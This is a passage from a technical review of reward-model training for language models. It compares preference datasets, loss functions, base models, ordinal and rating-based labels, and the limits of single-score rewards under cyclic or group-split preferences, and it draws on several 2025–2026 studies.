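Later results allow a partial test of that doubt. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, scored many reward models on seven benchmarks. Besides RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, they used PPE Preference (human votes from Chatbot Arena), PPE Correctness (questions with checkable answers), RMB (49 kinds of everyday task) and JudgeBench (difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding questions). The first column below is a model they trained on Preference 700K, the second is the 8-billion-parameter Llama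 model from the original 80,000 pairs, and the third is a new model with the same base and loss as the second:

| Benchmark | Preference 700K | Selected 80K | New data, 26 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.6 | 92.5 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 64.0 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | 63.6 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 62.9 | 60.3 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 69.1 | 69.2 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 72.1 | 71.8 | 92.8 |
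| JudgeBench | 63.5 | 62.0 | 80.0 |

The model trained on the selected 80,000 pairs beat the one trained on Preference 700K by 6.9 points on RewardBench and 9.1 on RewardBench 2, but averaged 1.2 points lower on the other five benchmarks. The first two models came from different training set-ups, so small differences mean little. (The RM-Bench paper gives the second model 70.1, not 71.8.) But an older Llama 3 model trained on Preference 700K shows the same pattern, trailing the model trained on the selected pairs by 7.8 and 10.2 points on the two versions of RewardBench and matching it on the rest.

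This probably happened because the data selection suited the kinds of distinction that both versions of RewardBench test. Memorised prompts can't explain it, since most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 were new. The 5.7-point effect of data in the original ablation is real on that benchmark, but it is a poor estimate of how much the reward model improved in general.

Other developers built variants of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model with modified losses or architectures, but Liu and colleagues conclude that none improved on the original overall. Two of the variants, LDL-Reward and QRM, scored 95.0 and 94.4 on RewardBench, slightly above the cleaned original's 94.3. On the other six benchmarks, they averaged 67.0 and 60.1, compared with 67.4 for the original. Liu and colleagues say that their conclusion may not hold for other model families.

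### Size and composition

To measure the effect of dataset size, Shen and colleagues trained reward models on increasingly large samples from the four datasets they had used for label flipping, and tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset. More data helped, though larger models gained less from each doubling. SafeRLHF had the largest average gains, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling. They cite an earlier estimate of 1.1% per doubling for summarising Reddit posts, up to about 65,000 pairs.

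On RewardBench, adding more of the same data often didn't help and sometimes lowered the score, and the choice of dataset mattered more. At every sample size, UltraFeedback gave the best Chat scores, HH-RLHF the best Reasoning scores and SafeRLHF the best Safety scores. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. They don't name the category, but it was presumably Safety, and it can't have been Reasoning, where HH-RLHF always scored best. The smaller dataset did better because it was about the right subject, which is a different advantage from having more accurate labels.

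They also tried choosing pairs by how much the two responses differed, according to a separate model that turns each response into a vector. For the 350-million-parameter reward model, pairs with dissimilar responses often gave better results than a random sample of the same size. For models of a billion parameters or more, choosing pairs this way made little difference. Like changes to the loss, sensible rules for choosing data don't always improve the reward model.

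### Curation by people and models

The 26 million pairs in the last column come from 40 million public preference pairs that Liu and colleagues gathered from more than 40 sources. They spent about nine months checking the pairs with fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. Language models described each pair's task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good response should contain, and how to judge it. Annotators then decided which response was better. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they could not leave the decision to a model. Their labels formed the test set for a reward model trained on labels from language models.

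The reward model's performance on that test set determined which pairs the team labelled next. For each test pair, the team looked for eight similar pairs if the model chose wrongly, or 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if it gave the human choice a probability p above one half. Several language models labelled these new pairs by vote, after seeing similar examples with human labels. The team repeated the cycle eight times.

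The factor 1 − p is 1 − σ(d), the weight that the logistic loss gives to a pair. Both methods focus on cases where the model is doing badly. The loss makes a larger update on the same pair with the same label, whereas the retrieval rule adds new pairs with new judgments.

The second stage applied the results to the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The team accepted a label if it matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage, and otherwise used the language models to decide. Another filter required the label to match the prediction of a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and also that of either the language models or the first reward model.

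The final models used only the logistic loss. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for the original Skywork model of the same size and 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Unlike the original selection, the new data raised scores by a wide margin on every benchmark except RewardBench, where there was little room for improvement.

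The team checked for prompts and responses copied from the benchmarks and found no remaining contamination. It also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning against different reward models. On four tests of written answers, the resulting models averaged 40.9 with the new reward model and 31.6 with the old one of the same size, compared with 33.2 for supervised fine-tuning alone. The training prompts came from the team's own preference data, which may have favoured its new reward model, but benchmark overfitting alone is unlikely to explain a nine-point difference.

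In several ablations that separated data quality from quantity, adding more pairs helped once the labels were good enough. On an early 16-million-pair version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on a model trained on the starting data. With curated pairs, scores kept rising as the team added more, with the largest gains in the second stage. During the final run on this version, the model overtook the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model after only 290,000 pairs.

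The team then compared ways of curating one batch from the first stage. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the models alone. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones might do better without human help.

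What the annotators had to work with mattered a great deal:

| Human curation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 |
| Plus descriptions of the pair | 72.1 |
| Plus search, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 |

Each method used a different subset of pairs, and models trained on those subsets before curation differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain in the second row could be chance. The 3.2-point gain in the last row is too large to be chance. In a separate check, people working without language-model tools matched the verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The full combination of models, human guidance and retrieved examples matched them on 93% and 84%.

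The team also reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and added them to the training data, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were presumably wrong, although the team did not check these pairs by hand. The curators used evidence from outside each pair to tell which labels were wrong, so a loss that depends only on the reward gap cannot make the same correction.

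### The base model

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* kept the data fixed and varied the base model. The researchers trained each of 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, on the small HelpSteer2 dataset and searched ten learning rates for each. With the logistic loss, RewardBench scores ranged from 54.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to 76.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. With regression on the ratings, they ranged from 53.9 to 88.1.

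Size explains only part of this spread. The researchers divided the models into three groups by size and compared the best in each with the Llama 3 model that most developers would have chosen. The best model was 3 to 14 points ahead, depending on the group and the training method. (The paper calls these relative percentage gains, but its full tables show they are differences in points.) Wrong labels in RewardBench probably don't explain the spread. Three annotators judged 50 of the pairs that the top ten models most often got wrong, and their majority vote agreed with the benchmark 98% of the time.

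The base model's earlier training also affected the score. The regression model scored 72.9 when it started from Llama 3.1 8B before any instruction tuning, and 84.2 when it started from Tulu 3 SFT, a version trained on example conversations. Further training of the base model lowered the score to 81.6 after DPO and then to 80.2 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reasoning fell the most of the four categories, which is surprising because the last round was meant to improve maths.

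The researchers looked for a way to predict these scores without training 40 reward models. Many of the 33 standard benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with the reward-model scores. The best predictor was ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, with examples written to fool language models. But benchmarks that correlated well across all 40 models did not reliably identify the best five. A formula combining two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters did better. Its average overlap with the actual top models was 18% higher than that of the best single benchmark. The researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same 40 models, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

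The small dataset probably exaggerates the importance of the base model. Llama 3 8B scored only 60.9 here with the logistic loss, while the older Llama 3 reward model trained on Preference 700K scored 84.7. The researchers report much overfitting and instability with the logistic loss, so some low scores may reflect a failed run more than a poor base model. In the original Skywork experiments, Gemma 27B beat Llama 8B by only 0.8 to 1.3 points on each of the first three datasets.

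Even with better data, the base model still mattered. With the same 26 million pairs and the same loss, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3 and Llama 3.2 1B averaged 72.3.

### Whether a large data effect rules out a loss effect

The sizes of the effects can't show on their own that the data matter much more than the loss, because they depend on which options we compare. In the Gemma experiments, changing from Preference 700K to the selected pairs gained 5.7 points, and changing from pointwise cross-entropy to the logistic loss gained 6.2, so the loss mattered more by that comparison. But the losses other than pointwise cross-entropy are within 1.5 points of each other. The data effect is also much larger if we include worse datasets. A model that Liu and colleagues trained on one public set of harmlessness comparisons scored 51.3 on RewardBench, about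 the same as guessing.

In the NormBT experiments, switching from Unified-Feedback to the Skywork data raised the logistic scores by 5 to 6 points, about four times as much as switching to NormBT did. Yet the gain from NormBT appeared with both datasets and both base models, which suggests that the smaller effect is also real.

The more serious problem is that data quality can hide differences between losses. Random label errors make the losses behave more alike, so a comparison on badly labelled data could miss a difference that would show up on clean data. Clean data, in turn, could hide the advantage of a loss designed to tolerate errors. The Skywork experiments can't detect either effect, because they compared several datasets using one loss and several losses using one dataset. They don't show how hinge or focal loss would have performed on Preference 700K.

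Running the missing combinations would help only if the effect was fairly large. Suppose again that two models disagree on 3% of RewardBench pairs. Testing whether the difference in their accuracy changes between datasets means comparing two such differences, which raises the standard error from 0.37 points to about 0.52. A loss's advantage would have to change by about a point to be reliably detectable on the benchmark.

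Sun and colleagues tested each training objective at several levels of label quality. They kept the number of annotations at 40,000 and had simulated annotators choose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the two true rewards. They tried six values of β from 0.5 to 10. For a true difference of 1, an annotator is right 62% of the time when β is 0.5 and almost always when β is 10.

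The classifiers overtook the Bradley–Terry models when about 10% of the labels were wrong. For every value of β, the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the true rewards multiplied by β, so the noise did not violate the assumption behind the logistic loss. With unlimited data, training with that loss would have recovered the right order. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from how models trained with the two objectives learn from a limited number of labels.

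The experiment compared pairwise with pointwise training on small networks with fixed inputs, so it is weak evidence about how hinge or focal loss would perform in a full language model. But it shows that the better objective can depend on data quality, which a comparison on a single curated dataset could not reveal.

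## What a single comparison leaves out

Even a correct preference label carries at most one bit of information, because it has only two possible values. The labels on the 80,000 pairs in the Gemma comparison therefore carry at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, of information about preferences. Each label records which response won, but not by how much, why, or whether the annotator could tell the two apart.

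Annotator mistakes further reduce the information a comparison provides. If the two responses are equally likely to be the better one and an annotator picks correctly 84% of the time, the label provides 0.37 bits of information about which is better. At 73% accuracy, it provides 0.16 bits.

More detailed labels raise the limit. A label with seven levels, from "much worse" through a tie to "much better", can supply up to 2.8 bits. Rating both responses from 0 to 4 can supply up to 4.6 bits. Annotators rarely use all the levels equally often, so the real amounts are lower.

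A typical dataset also has only N/2 comparisons for N responses. Sun and colleagues point out that estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and that the best known methods need N log³ N. The score therefore has to be computed from features of the response. Springall added features to the Bradley–Terry model in 1973, which turned it into logistic regression on the difference between two items' features. A reward model does the same, using the vectors from its base model as the features.

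### Why a loss cannot add information

The argument that labels are the limit has three steps:

1. During training, the model learns about the annotators' preferences only through their labels.
2. The loss is calculated from those labels and the model's scores. If two populations of annotators would produce the same labels, any model has the same loss for both.
3. No choice of loss can therefore lead to different models for the two populations, however different their preferences are.

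The general principle is the data-processing inequality from information theory, by which processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. The base model adds knowledge of what people like, but it adds the same knowledge whichever loss developers choose.

This argument gives an upper limit on what a model can learn, but not how close a model gets to it. Many different scoring rules can fit the same labels, and the loss can affect which one the model learns.

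Suppose a reward model scores responses by length and correctness, with both weights starting at zero. In all ten training pairs, the chosen response is correct and the rejected one is wrong. The chosen response is longer in nine pairs and shorter in the tenth. Correctness is less visible than length, so it differs by 0.5 within each pair, while length differs by 1.

After the first training step, the weights for length and correctness are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.5, so the model puts the tenth pair in the wrong order. With enough training, the logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin solution, which ignores length and orders every pair by correctness. Both models are trained on the same ten labels, but they would score a long wrong answer very differently.

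The gap on the tenth pair starts to improve once the loss gives that pair more than 5.4 times the weight of each of the others. With small training steps, focal loss (γ = 2) reaches this point when the other nine pairs have gaps of about 0.8, while the logistic loss reaches it at gaps of about 1.9. A model trained with focal loss would therefore start learning sooner to ignore length or, if the tenth label were a mistake, to reproduce the mistake.

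### Preference strength as an ordered category

If the labels limit accuracy, adding information to them should help more than changing the loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic way to use preference strength than the margins and multipliers that earlier teams chose by hand. It uses ordinal regression, which treats the label as one of seven ordered levels and learns the boundaries between them.

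Six thresholds divide the possible score gaps into seven intervals, with ties in the middle. The probability of a level is

σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability for the level the annotator chose. In the symmetric version, the thresholds on the negative side mirror those on the positive side, so the model learns only three numbers. With two levels and a single threshold at zero, the formula becomes the ordinary logistic loss.

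Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the gap is 0.8. The model gives a probability of 24% to "slightly better", 23% to "better", 10% to "much better" and 21% to a tie. The remaining 21% goes to the levels that favour the other response. If the annotator chose "slightly better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, the middle of the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. Widening the gap beyond 1 raises the loss, whereas the logistic loss would keep falling.

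Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. They compared their losses with the margin loss, the scaled loss and soft labels, which treat a stronger preference as a label that is more likely to be right. These are the averages over the six combinations:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
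| Logistic with a margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Logistic scaled by strength | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |

All five losses use the strength labels, so any difference between them comes from the loss or its tuning, not from extra annotation. On RewardBench, the symmetric loss beat the scaled loss by 1.8 points on average, but the difference ranged from +8.6 to −2.1 across the six combinations. The average difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could easily be chance. The ordinal losses also had an extra setting to tune, the strength of a penalty on the thresholds, which the team chose separately for each model and dataset.

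We need a comparison with the plain logistic loss to measure the value of the strength labels themselves. The paper gives one for the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, where the plain model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the ordinal model made 282. But the two models differ in both annotation and loss, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The figure of 282 also doesn't match the main results, where the ordinal model's category scores imply a minimum of nearly 400 errors. The two analyses may have used different checkpoints.

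When the plain model chose the wrong response, it scored that response higher than the right one by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. Afsharrad and colleagues present this 87% reduction as better calibration. But the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while nothing comparable limits the plain model's scores. Dividing all of the plain model's scores by 7.6 would give it the same average gap without changing any rankings. A fairer test would compare each model's score gaps when it is wrong with its gaps when it is right.

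#### What the noise tests show

The team then corrupted the training labels in two ways and retrained the ordinal model. One kind of noise moved a label up or down by one level at random, and the other replaced it with any of the seven levels. These are the RewardBench scores, compared with 84.3 for clean labels:

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
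| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

The paper's claim that performance with 25% random replacement matches the clean baseline holds on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench, where the score fell by 3.9 points. The noise is also milder than it sounds, since replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of them. This is because a random level favours the wrong response three times in seven.

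Moving every label by one level did no visible harm. These shifts go up and down equally often, so they create little of the systematic bias that Afsharrad and colleagues suggest the learned thresholds absorb. A shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse the winner. Accuracy therefore seems to have depended mostly on the winner and very little on the exact strength of the preference. This weakens the case that strength labels caused the improvement over the plain logistic loss.

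Each score comes from one run. In the noise tests, the ordinal loss's score rose by 3.8 points when the share of shifted labels went from 75% to 100%, which is hard to explain except by variation between runs. That rise is more than twice the ordinal loss's average lead over the scaled loss. The noise tests also covered only the ordinal loss, so they don't show that it is unusually robust.

### Rating each response

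Ratings add more information than preference strength does because annotators assess each response separately. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* found a large advantage for regression on ratings across 40 base models, and the best regression model scored 12 points higher on RewardBench than the best logistic one. But Wang and colleagues found that regression and the best pairwise loss performed almost equally well.

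The 40-model study was not designed to isolate the loss. The logistic models trained for one epoch on preference pairs, while the regression models trained for two epochs on more detailed labels, which rated several attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The researchers then searched for the attribute weights that best predicted preferences on held-out pairs.

HelpSteer2's 6,766 training pairs supply at most 6,766 bits of information, less than a kilobyte. Its ratings cover about 20,000 responses, and the helpfulness scores alone could supply up to 46,000 bits.

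Still, the ratings probably don't explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues' regression model also learned from ratings, but it beat their plain logistic model by only 1.5 points when both started from a 70-billion-parameter model. Its lead was much larger with smaller base models, where logistic training was often unstable. Regression gives each score a fixed target, so scores can't keep growing as they can under the logistic loss, and this may help when there are few pairs. Developers could measure how much of the advantage remains when both losses use the same judgments by deriving pairs from the ratings and training a logistic model on them for the same number of epochs.

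### Training on pairs and ratings together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of annotation in one model in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their method, SMORM, puts two scoring heads on the same language model. One learns from preference pairs with the logistic loss, and the other learns to predict attribute ratings by minimising squared error. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. The pairs and ratings can come from different datasets.

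The main experiments used Gemma 2B. One combined 400,000 pairs with 240,000 responses rated by a GPT model, and another combined 40,000 pairs with the human ratings in HelpSteer2. These are the RewardBench scores:

| Method | 400,000 pairs | 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, pairs only | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| GRM, pairs only | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Regression, ratings only | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| SMORM, pairwise head | 72.8 | 71.0 |
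| SMORM, ratings head | 63.6 | 65.4 |

Adding ratings raised the score of SMORM's pairwise head by 4.6 and 6.8 points over ordinary logistic training. GRM achieved most of that gain without any ratings, scoring only 1.3 and 1.5 points below SMORM. GRM keeps the logistic loss but also trains the model to write responses, in this version by imitating examples, so it learns from the text of the responses as well as from the labels.

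GRM's result is good evidence against the claim that labels set a practical limit. Each label gives at most one bit of information about preferences, but a response contains hundreds of words the model can learn from. An objective that uses those words can help the model recognise what the labels have in common, even though it adds no new judgments.

The ratings-only models did badly here, unlike in the 40-model study. One likely reason is that SMORM's ratings head averages all the attributes equally, so verbosity may count as much as correctness, whereas the 40-model study fitted the weights to preferences. Ratings contain more information than a comparison, but developers still have to decide how much weight to give each attribute.

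Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to added information. They use Fisher information to measure how precisely the training data determine the model's parameters. Training on ratings adds a second term to the Fisher information, so the parameter estimates vary less from one dataset to another. This works if the rated attributes are positively related to overall quality. A new loss function computed from the same pairwise labels would not add this term.

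As a control, the team trained a pairwise model and a ratings model separately, then averaged their scores. In a best-of-N test with unfamiliar prompts, the averaged scores did worse than the ordinary pairwise model, while SMORM did better than both. This is some evidence that the ratings help only when both objectives train the same underlying layers. The RewardBench comparison has no similar control, such as a logistic model that also trains on pairs derived from the ratings.

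### Written reasons

A preference label also leaves out the reason for the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that reason to the training of a generative reward model. This kind of model reads both responses, writes a critique and names the better one, instead of outputting a score.

Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the right response. With only two options, a model can often be right for a bad reason. The team compared model critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter model. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each critique, including its own, matched the human one, so some critiques counted as flawed may have made valid points that the human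 had not mentioned.

The new method, RM-NLHF, gives the reward model an extra reward when it chooses correctly and the main points of its critique match those of the human critique. Human critiques are scarce, so the team trained a second model to predict this extra reward for pairs without them. They kept updating the second model during training because the reward model's critiques changed as it improved.

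The paper includes a control that the other studies mostly lack. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with the same settings, but without the critique reward. This control averaged 61.6% accuracy on seven benchmarks, and the model trained with the critique reward averaged 63.4%. (The paper prints the second average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) Accuracy was higher with the critique reward on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The gain must come from the critique reward, though that reward also adds the judgment of the language model that compares the critiques.

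The results also depended on how the team used the critiques. When the model could earn the extra reward even after choosing the wrong response, the average fell to 62.8%. In another experiment, using critiques for the pairs that had them and the ordinary reward for the rest gave worse results than ignoring the critiques altogether, so added information can hurt if the objective handles it badly.

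The benefit was larger in some practical uses. When the reward models were used to choose the best of eight programs on the HumanEval+ coding test, the chosen programs passed 86.0% of the time with RM-NLHF and 75.0% with the control. The original language model scored 77.1% without selection, so selecting with the control made the results slightly worse.

### What one score cannot represent

Some preferences don't fit on a single scale, however much data developers collect. Ties are the easiest case to fix. Suppose everyone finds two responses equally good, and annotators who have to choose pick each one half the time. Another pair of responses divides people into two equal camps with strong opposing preferences. The labels split 50–50 for both pairs, so the logistic loss gives both a reward gap of zero. If annotators can declare a tie, they mostly do so for the first pair and never for the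 second.

The ordinal loss has a level for ties, but Afsharrad and colleagues did not test the effect of that level separately. In *SoliReward*, allowing ties improved the video generator but not the reward model's accuracy.

#### Cycles

Cycles are harder. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses like this:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
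- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Each group is consistent, but two thirds of all annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Training with the logistic loss gives all three responses the same score, since each wins half its comparisons. With ties broken at random, the model matches 50% of new labels. The best possible ranking matches 55.6%, because it agrees with the majority on two pairs and disagrees on the third. A model that takes both responses as input together could match 66.7%.

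General preference models do this by replacing the difference between two scores with a function of the pair. For example, a model could give each response two numbers, u and v, and calculate the gap between A and B as

u(A) · v(B) − v(A) · u(B).

Swapping two responses reverses the sign of the gap between them, as it should. If three responses are equally spaced around a circle, the gaps from A to B, B to C and C to A can all be positive. Ordinary scores can't produce this cycle, whatever loss is used to train them.

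RM-NLHF can also represent cycles because it reads both responses before choosing, but its results don't show a consistent advantage for pairwise models. On the same seven benchmarks, its 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.4%, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with an ordinary scoring head averaged 68.7%. Its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of a 70-billion-parameter model with a scoring head. The models also differed in base model and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reading both responses.

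Most reward-model benchmarks can't show the advantage of pairwise models on cyclic preferences. RewardBench, for example, has only one pair per prompt, and one pair can't form a cycle. Pairwise models are also less convenient for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each response. RM-NLHF got these scores by running a tournament among the responses, but if the preferences form a true cycle, the winner can depend on the order of the matches.

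#### Groups that want different things

Disagreement can be a problem even with only two responses. Suppose A is a short answer and B explains every step. Experts make up 60% of the annotators and always prefer A. Beginners make up the other 40% and always prefer B. If the dataset doesn't record who labelled each pair, the average loss for any function φ of the gap is

0.6 · φ(d) + 0.4 · φ(−d).

The logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, which scores A higher and matches 60% of the labels. If there were no groups and every annotator picked A with a probability of 60%, the average loss would be the same for every loss function φ and every score gap d, so no loss on the pooled pairs can distinguish the two populations. A model whose input included whether the user was a beginner could choose correctly every time in the first population, but no model could achieve more than 60% in the second.

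Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information like this hidden context, because it affects the annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that, with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. They suggest predicting a distribution of scores for each response, so that developers can use a wide spread as a sign of disagreement. These distributions can't be used to recover the groups from this one pair, since a small difference in average score with a narrow spread and a larger difference with a wide spread can both produce a 60–40 split.

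The Bradley–Terry model allows annotators to disagree. Sun and colleagues derive it from one set of assumptions: every response has a true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Groups of annotators with stable preferences break the last assumption, because a person's choice on one pair then helps predict their choice on the next. Recording an anonymous identifier for each annotator would let developers look for such patterns.

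Pooled comparisons can also hide the best compromise. Suppose developers add response C, which gives the short answer first and the explanation below. Experts value A at 10, C at 9 and B at 0. Beginners value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. The average values are 6 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C, so C is the best response for the population as a whole.

The logistic loss instead ranks A first, because experts prefer A to both alternatives and it therefore wins 60% of the time against each. If both groups valued C at 1 rather than 9, every comparison would have the same result, although C would be the worst response on average. Even unlimited, error-free comparisons can't distinguish these two situations, so no loss can rank C first in one and last in the other.

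Preference strength would show the difference if both groups used the scale the same way. In the original case, experts would call A slightly better than C, while beginners would call C much better than A. As in the earlier 60–40 example, the scaled loss would score C above A. C also easily beats B, so the reward model would rank C first. But the model's accuracy on ordinary pairwise labels would fall from 60% to 53%, because most annotators prefer A to C.
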